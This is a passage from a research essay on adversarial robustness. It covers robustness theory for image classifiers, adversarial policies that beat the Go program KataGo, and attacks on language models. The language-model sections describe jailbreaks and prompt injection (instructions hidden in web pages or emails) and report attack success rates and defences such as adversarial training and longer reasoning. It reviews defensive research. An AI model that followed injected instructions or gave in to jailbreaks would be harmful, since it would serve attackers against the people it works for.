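A mixture of easy and hard puzzles could even produce the steady gains. Suppose images from two classes fall into 20 equally common groups, and under attack the label in each group depends on a table twice as long as the previous group's. A learner can memorise a table once it has seen most of the entries. Each doubling of the dataset then lets the learner memorise roughly one more table, which adds about 2.5 points to its accuracy under attack because it goes from guessing to answering correctly on 5% of the images. As with the hypercube and keyed-function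 tasks, an efficient learner's curve would look the same whether the tables were arbitrary or came from short secret keys.

The scaling law is also compatible with a milder computational limit. By the formula of Bartoldson and colleagues, halving the remaining avoidable loss takes about 370 times as much computing. This growth is only polynomial, so the limit could exist without cryptographic hardness, and a better algorithm could remove it. Still, halving the loss a handful of times would take more computing than anyone can buy.

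A weaker form of World 3 also remains possible. The generated-image experiments show that 50,000 photographs are enough for at least about 71% robust accuracy, even when the network trains only on generated images. Nobody knows whether 50,000 photographs are enough for 90%. Data may well become the limiting factor somewhere between the current record and human accuracy.

### A cleaner experiment

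To distinguish these possibilities, researchers could vary the number of distinct photographs and the amount of computing independently. They would collect, say, 50 million photographs from the same sources with the same labelling procedure, and remove near-duplicates. They would then train networks on random subsets of 50,000, 500,000, 5 million and 50 million photographs, using totals of 10¹⁷, 10¹⁹, 10²¹ and 10²³ computing operations for each subset size. For each of the 16 combinations, they would use separate validation images to choose the best network size and number of passes through the training data.

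Each computing budget would have to cover all computation, including attacks during training, the search for good settings and any generator. Generators would learn only from the same subset as the classifier, and no filter or starting network could be trained on outside data. People would check the attacked test images so that images that no longer match their labels don't count as failures.

For a given number of photographs, accuracy may level off as computing power grows. If it levels off at a higher value when there are more photographs, world 3 or a steep trade-off is likely. Measuring the computing power needed to reach a fixed accuracy, such as 70%, would help to tell these apart. If ten times as many photographs reduced it a thousandfold, extra data would be replacing computation. If no amount of computing power tested reached 70% with 50,000 photographs but a modest amount did with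 5 million, the small dataset might lack the necessary information, although a computation too large to run could still succeed. A new method that raised accuracy on the smallest dataset to the level of a larger one would support world 5, as generated images already do in part.

The same grid should include artificial tasks with known answers. Researchers could hide a keyed function in some images and an arbitrary table in others. Each image would also contain a clue that reveals the label but that the attacker can erase. With a 20-bit key, a program built with knowledge of the design could try all of the keys, about a million. If ordinary training still plateaued on this task, that would show that a plateau can reflect a poor method rather than a real barrier.

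Collecting 50 million comparable photographs would be expensive. A cheaper experiment would draw both the training and the test images from one fixed image generator, which could supply unlimited new examples from exactly the same distribution as the test set. The results would apply directly only to that generator's images, but the experimenters would know that an efficient program produces the data, which nobody can show for photographs.

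## Explanations based on the network and its training

Generated images and better architectures have made image networks more robust without any new photographs, so part of the weakness must come from how people build and train networks. In some artificial tasks, data are plentiful and a fast method finds a robust classifier, yet ordinary training produces a network that small changes to the input can fool. These tasks belong to world 5, in which an efficient method could succeed but researchers are using another one.

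### Two concentric spheres

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained networks to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, one of radius 1 and the other of radius 1.3. A robust classifier only has to compare a point's distance from the centre with 1.15. Its classification then stays the same if the point moves by less than 0.15 in any direction, or by any amount along its sphere.

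Their main network had two hidden layers of 1,000 ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. They trained it on 50 million different points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then attacked it by moving points in small steps that increased the loss, keeping each point on its own sphere so that its true label never changed. The nearest error they found was on average 0.18 away from a random point on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

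Errors can be this rare and still be close to almost everything because of the geometry of high-dimensional spheres. Gilmer and colleagues proved that if a classifier is right on a share p of the inner sphere, the average distance to its nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the curve below it. For n = 500, a classifier that errs on 1% of points has an error within about 0.10 of a typical point. With one error in ten million points, the distance is still at most about 0.23. For an average distance of 0.5, the error rate would have to fall to about one in 4 × 10²⁸.

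The concentration argument for world 1 fails for MNIST, as it does for CIFAR-10. Gilmer and colleagues found a region that contains 1% of the images but is at an average ℓ2 distance of 6.59 from an image. A network they trained misclassified 0.7% of the digits, but the average distance from an image to the nearest error was 1.3. The geometry of the digits would therefore allow a much more robust classifier with the same error rate.

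A different network can solve the spheres task perfectly. It squares the output of each hidden neuron and adds up the results, so the boundary between its two answers is an ellipsoid, α₁z₁² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1, where z is a rotated copy of the input. The network is perfect if every coefficient α lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. Training on unlimited data produced a perfect network. When trained on one million points, the network still made no errors on 20 million test points, but at least 325 of its 500 coefficients were outside this range. The effects of these incorrect coefficients average out on a typical input, but an attacker can move the input towards the directions in which the coefficients are too large.

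Training can even create adversarial examples in a network that starts with a perfect solution. The researchers started this network with every coefficient in the right range, and adversarial examples appeared after 1,000 training steps, even though the average loss on test points fell. This can happen because training minimises the average loss, which hardly depends on inputs that almost never occur.

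The main experiment rules out a shortage of data and the lack of an efficient robust classifier as explanations for the network's failure. Bubeck and colleagues replied that the example concerns only specific classifiers, because a linear rule applied to the input's length is both efficient and robust. This is a good answer to the argument that the spheres are evidence that adversarial examples are inevitable. The existence of that rule also makes the task a clear case of world 5.

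*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a more general method that doesn't require knowing in advance that length separates the two spheres. It uses distances between data points and gives a nearly perfect robust classifier from a modest number of examples. Copying the label of the nearest training point, though also simple, fails on the outer sphere, because a typical outer point is about 1.84 from other outer points but only 1.64 from inner ones. The paper adds that adversarial training of standard networks is extremely difficult on the spheres when the dimension is large.

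### Why gradient descent can end at a fragile network

Many settings of a network's weights fit the same training data, and gradient descent tends to reach some kinds of solution rather than others, which theorists call implicit bias. This bias often helps networks classify new inputs correctly, but it can also make them vulnerable to adversarial examples.

Suppose the data form 100 tight clusters in 10,000 dimensions, and the cluster centres are mutually perpendicular vectors of length 100. Fifty clusters are in the positive class and fifty are in the negative. Any two centres are about 141 apart, so a classifier that picks the nearest centre stays correct when an input is changed by up to about 71.

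A classifier could add up all the positive centres, subtract all the negative ones, and use the resulting vector w as its weights. An input x at a positive centre gets a score ⟨w, x⟩ of 100² = 10,000, because the other centres are perpendicular to it and contribute nothing. The classifier labels every cluster correctly. But an attacker can subtract 1% of each positive centre from x and add 1% of each negative one. Each of these 100 shifts has length 1 and lowers the score by 100, so together they bring it down to zero. Because the shifts are perpendicular, their combined length is only √100 = 10.

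With k clusters whose centres have length √d, a change of size about √(d/k) can fool the averaging classifier, while fooling the best classifier requires a change of order √d. The averaging classifier is fooled by a smaller change because it responds to movement in all k directions at once.

A ReLU network can avoid this problem by having one neuron for each cluster, with a threshold that keeps its output at zero unless the input overlaps substantially with that cluster's centre. Shifts of 1% do not activate any of the wrong neurons. In the example, an attacker would have to move an input at a cluster's centre by about 50 to deactivate the right neuron.

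Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) proved in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* that training does not lead to such a network. They studied two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. If the training loss gets small enough, the network converges to a solution that classifies new inputs well but fails under a change of about √(d/k). This happens however wide the network is, even though a robust network with only k neurons exists. The same change, up to its sign, fools the network on almost all inputs and also works on every other network to which training might converge.

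*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) contains an earlier theorem that covered only attacks on the training examples and required fewer examples than dimensions. The 2023 theorem covers new inputs and much larger training sets. Frei and colleagues also point out that when the clusters are tight, copying the label of the nearest training example is robust to changes of order √d. This method is fast and uses the same training data as the network, so neither a lack of data nor computational hardness explains why the network is not robust.

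In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) analysed the training process and proved that the weights of each hidden neuron approach an average of the cluster centres in one class. Their proof needs the dimension d to be at least of order k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters. This is unrealistic, but the same averaging appeared in a simulation with 10 clusters in 3,072 dimensions. They also proved that if every training example is labelled with its cluster instead of its class, gradient descent learns the clusters separately and the classifier is about as robust as possible.

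They tested this idea on CIFAR-10 by merging its ten classes into two groups of five. They trained one network to tell the two groups apart and another to recognize all ten classes, then combined the second network's outputs into the same two groups. The second network was more robust, and the same was true for odd and even digits in MNIST. But finer labels also give a network more information, and ordinary networks trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes still fail on nearly every image at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. If averaging causes these failures, ten labels are far too few to prevent it.

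In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) changed the network instead of the labels. They replaced the ReLU with a function that raises each neuron's output to a power, such as 3, and adjusts for the length of its weights. In the example above, the attack adds 1% of each of the fifty negative centres. With averaging, these contributions add up to 50%. With one neuron per cluster and outputs raised to the third power, each contributes 0.0001%, and all fifty add up to 0.005%.

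Min and Vidal proved that a network of this form would be robust, but at first only conjectured that training finds it. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) report that Min and Vidal have since proved the conjecture for gradient flow. So on such data, a small change to the network is enough for the usual training method to find a robust solution.

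Even when training moves towards the most robust solution, it may take far too long to reach it. Smorodinsky and colleagues analysed a network with two ReLU neurons and two training examples, at −1 and +1 on a line. Gradient descent moves the boundary towards the best position, 0, but from almost every starting point the remaining distance shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is the number of steps. Halving the distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a million to a trillion. Smorodinsky and colleagues think larger networks are unlikely to avoid this problem, although their proof covers only the two-neuron case. This computational obstacle is specific to gradient descent, since the midpoint between −1 and +1 can be calculated immediately.

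These theorems all concern ordinary training, in which nobody attacks the inputs. Adversarial training would penalise the averaging solution, because that solution would misclassify attacked training examples. The theorems therefore help explain why ordinary networks are so fragile, but not why adversarially trained ones still misclassify about a quarter of attacked CIFAR-10 images.

### Features that share directions

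A related explanation concerns how networks store information. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside networks, often describe a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's outputs. A layer with 20 neurons has room for only 20 perpendicular directions, but it can represent more than 20 features if their directions overlap. This packing, called superposition, works well as long as few features are active at once.

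If hidden activity h is the sum of features with strengths aᵢ and directions vᵢ of length 1, reading off feature j gives

⟨vⱼ, h⟩ = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ ⟨vⱼ, vᵢ⟩, summed over all i ≠ j

The sum is interference from the other features. Suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.05. Changing feature j directly moves its reading by up to 0.05. If 100 other features each overlap with it by 0.1, changing all of them in the right directions moves the reading by up to another 100 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.5. Ordinary inputs rarely activate so many interfering features together.

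Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this explanation in small networks that compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by changing how often each feature was active, since the networks represented more features when each was active less often. Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable to attacks 10% as long as the average input, except that vulnerability dipped where features settled into pairs pointing in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition, and networks trained without it had about twice as much interference between features. The experiments support a causal link in both directions, though changing how often features are active changes the data as well as the amount of superposition.

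The evidence from real networks is weaker because nobody knows their true features. Gorton and Lewis compared versions of ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier, that other researchers had trained against attacks of different sizes. They fitted sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a few features at a time. The more robust the classifier, the more accurately the autoencoder rebuilt its activity, which they took as a sign of less superposition. Strongly attacked images also activated about 2.8 times as many features in the network's last stage as unattacked images did. They could not reduce superposition directly to test whether robustness improved.

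In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) controlled superposition more directly, by setting the width of a layer. In their artificial task, each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence. A linear network must pass this evidence through a narrow layer. With 6 classes and a 2-dimensional layer, the attacks a standard program found had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the best attack predicted from the interference (1 means the same direction). With 90 classes and a 30-dimensional layer, the similarity was 0.92.

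When the layer had one dimension for each class, 1,000 attempts at each tested budget produced no adversarial examples. Any change large enough to alter the network's answer also altered the correct answer. Superposition therefore causes the vulnerability in this task. Adding strong correlations between features in the data also made attacks transfer between separately trained networks. When the features were independent, the networks arranged them differently, and an attack on one network worked on another only 5% of the time. When the features were strongly correlated, the networks arranged them in nearly the same way, and attacks transferred 98% of the time.

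Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers, a common type of image network, with a narrow layer just before the output. They used the overlap between class directions to predict how each attack would affect the scores of the other classes. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

| Width of the narrow layer | Ordinary accuracy | Mean overlap between class directions | Correlation between predicted and measured effects |
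|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59% | 0.61 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 79% | 0.43 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 87% | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 89% | 0.12 | 0.16 |

Interference predicts the attacks very well in the narrowest network, which is also the least accurate, but predicts little at width 10. Ordinary CIFAR-10 networks usually have hundreds of dimensions before the output and are still easy to attack, so overlap between classes in the final layer cannot be the main reason for their vulnerability in general. Strong weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, can restore the effect by making a wide network use only a few dimensions. Finer features may also overlap in earlier layers, but the experiment did not measure this. The paper concludes that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

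Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, offers a reason why adversarial training reduces superposition, as Gorton and Lewis observed. Elimadi used the same kind of small network, with 30 strong features and 70 weak ones that were 30 times smaller. At each of four sparsity levels, adversarial training removed exactly the 70 weak features, whereas ordinary training kept all 100 at the two sparsest settings. Superposition fell because the network had fewer features left to store.

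The weak features were designed to be extremely fragile. None was larger than 0.2, and the attacker's budget was roughly 1, so an attacker could erase any of them. They resemble the label-revealing coordinate in the hard tasks more than they resemble the non-robust features of photographs, most of whose content survives an attack.

This result suggests another explanation for the ResNet18 evidence. Adversarial training may make a network more robust by removing fragile features, and reduce superposition only as a side effect. Robust networks would then have less superposition even if superposition did not make networks vulnerable. Elimadi did not test real networks, so both explanations remain possible.

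### Whether networks are too small

A network might also fail because it has too few weights to represent a robust classifier. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), Bubeck and Sellke proved, under certain assumptions about the data and noise in the labels, that a network needs about n × d weights to fit n examples in d dimensions smoothly, so that a small change in the input can cause only a small change in the output. If the fit need not be smooth, about n weights can be enough. For CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images with 3,072 dimensions each, n × d is about 154 million.

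Many networks are smaller than this, but the theorem does not seem to explain why they aren't robust. It concerns fitting the training data robustly, which Prach and Lampert's network could already do on CIFAR-10. Frei and colleagues also note that training can leave a network fragile even when it has plenty of weights.

*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) is more relevant to new images. It proves that for some data with well-separated classes, a network of moderate size can fit the training set robustly, but only a network exponentially large in the data's dimension can be robust on new inputs. This holds even for some data that a linear classifier can separate. Such data belong to world 2, as the hypercube task does in high dimensions. If the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface, the required size is exponential in the surface's dimension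 instead.

These results are about the worst case, and human vision is evidence that photographs are not among the worst cases. In the scaling experiments, network size seemed to be a serious limit on ImageNet but less so on CIFAR-10.

### How a network fails and why nobody found a better one

A description of what goes wrong inside a network can be correct without ruling out computational hardness. If someone trained a network on the keyed-function task and examined its neurons, they would find that it relies on the label bit, and they could show that flipping this bit changes the answer. That would fully explain how the network fails. But no efficient training method does better because of the secret key, which could not be found by examining the network. A network trained on the hypercube task could look the same inside, although its problem is a lack of examples.

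A computational limit could also make networks vulnerable through averaging and superposition. If a robust rule is too hard to find, training will combine whatever predictive features are available, and the resulting network will have some internal structure that an attacker can exploit.

The spheres and the clusters belong in world 5 because another fast method succeeds on them. For photographs, adversarial training is partly such a method. It raises robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from almost zero to well over 50% using only the original images, so much of the fragility of ordinary networks comes from training them only for average accuracy. None of the theorems about implicit bias establishes whether a further change of method could close the remaining gap between the best networks and people.

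Superposition might account for some of that gap without involving cryptography or a bad algorithm. Gorton and Lewis suggest that if it is the main cause of adversarial examples, there is an unavoidable trade-off, because superposition lets a small network represent as many features as a much larger one. Robust networks would then need more neurons for the same features. That could take a lot of computation, but giving each feature its own dimension requires only as many dimensions as there are features, which is far from exponential growth. To test this, researchers would have to reduce superposition in a real image network while keeping its training data the same, and then measure robust accuracy on new images. Gorton and Lewis had no method for doing so.

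## Evidence from language models and Go programs

Robustness does not seem to be mainly a matter of having enough data. Go programs can produce almost unlimited training data by playing against themselves, and language models train on up to trillions of words. Yet attackers have beaten superhuman Go programs with strategies that fail against amateurs, and they still find ways to mislead the best language models.

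### Go programs that lose to weak players

The rules of Go determine the winner of every game, so a program that plays against itself can generate as much correctly labelled data as its computing power allows. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned this way. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program searches possible continuations before each move.

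In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program purely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker plays legal moves that lead to positions KataGo misjudges, whereas an attack on an image classifier slightly alters an input. The first version got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, although its training used only 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's.

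The researchers then added a rule against premature passing and trained a new attacker, which found a deeper weakness. The attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture. This "cyclic" attack won 97% of games against KataGo running with enough search to play far above human level. The attacker itself loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the strategy from the attacker's games and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help.

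KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with the cyclic attack under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo searched only lightly. But after the attacker was trained further, it won 47% of games against the same network when KataGo searched much more heavily.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences for KataGo, and new attackers beat all of them. The first was KataGo's own training on attack positions, which had continued into 2024. The second alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer trained from scratch on its own games. A convolutional network processes the board by combining small neighbourhoods, so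 it might miss a large ring.

| Program under attack | Type of attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | Cyclic | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | New type | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
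| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Transformer program | Cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games after the nine rounds won only 4% when KataGo searched 4,096 steps per move. Tseng and colleagues report that a network combining convolutions with a transformer, described in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), was more robust on a set of cyclic positions but still vulnerable.

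### Why more self-play may not help

A simple shortage of games is a poor explanation for these losses. KataGo has had enough data to become far stronger than any human, yet a novice can learn to avoid the cyclic trap from a short explanation. So a simple way to avoid it exists, which counts against worlds 1 and 2 for this weakness. Every practical Go program must have some weaknesses, because perfect play is computationally infeasible, but this is one that people would notice.

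KataGo may still have lacked the right training games. Self-play produces only the positions that two copies of the same program reach, and neither copy is trained to set this trap. Suppose a position of this kind arises once in a billion self-play games. A program that plays 100 million games then has about a 90% chance of never seeing one, and ten times as many games would produce one example on average. A method that looked for such positions could supply thousands. This fits world 5, in which a better method would succeed.

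The results also do not show that robust play is intractable to learn. In the keyed-function task, one fixed attack defeats every efficient learner, even those that train on attacked examples. In the nine-round Go experiment, by contrast, KataGo soon learned to win more than 95% of games against each fixed attacker it trained on, but it failed against new variants that look almost the same to people.

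Tseng and colleagues suggest that a large enough collection of attacks might produce a fully robust program. In their experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. The evidence would also be consistent with a trade-off between data and computation, because a few variants might be enough in principle to identify the general rule about rings, even if today's networks need far more.

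They think self-play itself is a likely cause, since an opponent with the same strengths and blind spots gives a program little reason to explore. Experiments on smaller games support the idea that the training method matters. *GARIP* (2026) compares ordinary self-play with a method that keeps a program close to a running average of its earlier versions. The researchers froze each trained program and measured how often a newly trained opponent could beat it at Connect Four, Othello, Animal Shogi and Hex. The averaging method helped where ordinary self-play cycled through strategies, each beating the last. Where there was no such cycling, programs trained by ordinary self-play were the hardest to exploit. It is unknown whether the averaging method would protect a superhuman Go program.

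### How text differs from images

An attacker can shift every number in an image by a tiny amount, but can change text only by adding, removing or replacing whole tokens, which are words or parts of words. There is also no agreed perturbation budget for text, because the number of changed words is a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed. For example, adding "not" can reverse the correct answer, while rewriting a whole paragraph may leave it the same.

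This makes adversarial training harder to define. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) point out in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* that the method requires a known set of changes that preserve the correct answer, and that nobody can list all such changes to a text in advance. Developers therefore train against the attacks they know, and attackers look for others. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of cases in which a particular attack works, rather than robust accuracy. As with images, a low rate may only mean that the attack was weak.

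People also disagree about the correct answer to some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give help that its developers have forbidden. If an attacker rewrites a harmful request as a general question, the model may be right to answer it, even if the answer also serves the original purpose. Zaremba and colleagues found that human judges often disagreed about whether such answers broke the rules. These cases resemble the attacked CIFAR-10 images that people no longer recognise as the original class.

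Prompt injection is often easier to judge. An attacker hides instructions in material the model reads while working, such as a web page or an email, and the model should ignore those instructions.

### Model size, training and the attacker's effort

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* uses classification tasks, such as deciding whether an email is spam, which avoids most disputes about the correct answer. It tests models with 7.6 million to 14 billion weights. Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film-review classification, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in one family but less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, one model was easier to attack than another in the same family, despite being more than 50 times larger.

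Adversarial training helped much more. Each round added 200 newly attacked examples, and after five rounds the attack success rate on several tasks had fallen from above 90% to below 20%. Further training brought it below 5%. So about a thousand attacked examples greatly improved robustness, at least in models already trained on hundreds of billions of tokens of ordinary text. For this narrow type of attack, neither a lack of data nor computational intractability prevented robust learning.

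The protection carried over only partly to other attacks. Larger models kept most of it when the attacker's text appeared in a slightly different place, but no model reliably resisted attacks that put the text at the beginning. As in Go, the models learned to resist the attacks they had seen but failed against a variation.

When a defender doubled the adversarial training for a model of a given size, the attacker needed less than twice as much computing to keep the same success rate. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, so defenders might eventually overtake attackers if the trend continues.

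Measurements from 2026 also give a mixed picture of model size:

- Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured how much computing an attacker needs to succeed half the time. Going from a model with half a billion weights to one with 7 billion raised the cost 20-fold for an attack that uses the model's gradients. Most of this increase arose because the larger model takes about 15 times as much computing to run. For a cheap attack based on ready-made templates, the cost rose only 2.8-fold, and 94% of attempts still succeeded within ten tries.
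- *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) compares three models that score the quality of answers, all trained on 26 million comparisons. The one with 3 billion weights was generally more robust than those with 1 billion and 8 billion.
- *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) tests 21 models that learn a task from examples in the prompt, some of which have the wrong label. Among models that could do the task well without the wrong labels, those with more capacity tolerated more of them.

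Further training can undo earlier gains. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested one model after each of three successive stages of training. The template attack succeeded 50% of the time after the first stage, 67% after the second and 90% after the third. The model's size stayed the same and its total training data grew with each stage, so the objectives or examples used in the later stages must have weakened its defences, which fits world 5.

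*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, July 2026) describes the largest published experiment in adversarial training for language models. The researchers trained an attacking model at OpenAI against a varied group of defending models that were learning at the same time. This used about as much computing as the reinforcement learning behind one of OpenAI's recent flagship models. They then used the attacker's prompt injections to train GPT-5.6. In a test based on a public competition, with scenarios the attacker had not trained on, the attacker succeeded against GPT-5.6 less than 4% of the time. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in tests that used the strongest attacks or types of task kept out of training. Wallace and colleagues say that robustness remains far from solved.

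This method rewards one model for finding the other's weaknesses, which addresses the problem with self-play in Go. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of strategies, and a more varied group of defenders led it to look for different ones. Models and computing power produced the attacks, much as they produced the generated images that improved CIFAR-10 classifiers. The improvement therefore suggests that earlier training had made poor use of what was available. It could also reflect a trade-off, because the project increased computing power and the number of attacked examples at the same time.

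No study appears to have tested whether the vulnerability of language models has a statistical or a computational explanation. Larger models in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* needed fewer attacked examples but more computing to reach the same robustness, which looks like a trade-off between data and computing. However, larger models also learn more from their original training text, so they may have needed fewer attacked examples because they started with more useful knowledge. The grid experiment for photographs, which varies data and computing independently, could separate the two explanations for text too. Researchers would have to start from models trained on the same text and choose a task with a fixed set of permitted changes to the input and an undisputed correct answer.

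### More computing when the model answers

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and users or developers can let them reason for longer. Zaremba and colleagues tested whether this made two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, more robust without any adversarial training for the tasks. In one test, the models solved arithmetic problems that came with a passage written by an attacker, which they were told to ignore. For a fixed amount of attacker effort, the attack's success rate generally fell towards zero as the models reasoned longer. Human testers needed an average of 11 attempts to get o1-preview to break its rules at the lowest reasoning setting and 22.6 at the highest. But when a program reworded harmful requests until it got a useful answer, longer reasoning hardly helped, largely because it was unclear which answers broke the rules.

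Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar effects in open models. When they raised one model's reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of injected instructions it ignored rose from about 35% to about 75%. Resistance to harmful requests did not improve.

Longer reasoning can also create a risk if attackers can read it. If each token has a chance p of revealing something harmful or secret, the chance that at least one of L tokens does so is 1 − (1 − p)^L. For p = 0.01%, this is about 1% after 100 tokens and 80% after 16,000. When Wu and colleagues counted unwanted content in the reasoning as a failure, one model's robustness to prompt injection fell from about 90% to below 20%.

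The benefit of more reasoning also depends on the model's earlier training. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which analyses a large public competition, reports that reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust and that longer reasoning hardly helped o3-mini. For attacked images, *Get RICH or Die Scaling* notes that more reasoning by a version of o1 lowered the attack success rate only from 46% to 39%. In its own experiments, the gains from more reasoning were larger after adversarial training.

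These experiments measure the computation needed to run a trained model, whereas world 4 concerns the computation needed to find a robust one. If longer reasoning makes the same model more robust, its weights already contain a better classifier that takes more steps to run. The improvements required a feasible amount of computation, which counts against a strict version of world 2, where a robust classifier exists but takes too much computation to run, for these tasks. The experiments don't measure how much data or computation it took to learn the weights. If extra reasoning does not help, this may be because the model never learned what it needed, which could happen in world 3, 4 or 5.

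Go programs also compute at answer time, by searching before each move. Increasing KataGo's search from 4,096 steps per move to 10 million reduced the cyclic attacker's win rate from 97% to 72%, but each move could then take more than an hour on a powerful home computer. People can recognise the same danger with far less calculation, so the amount of search KataGo needs reflects what its network failed to learn.
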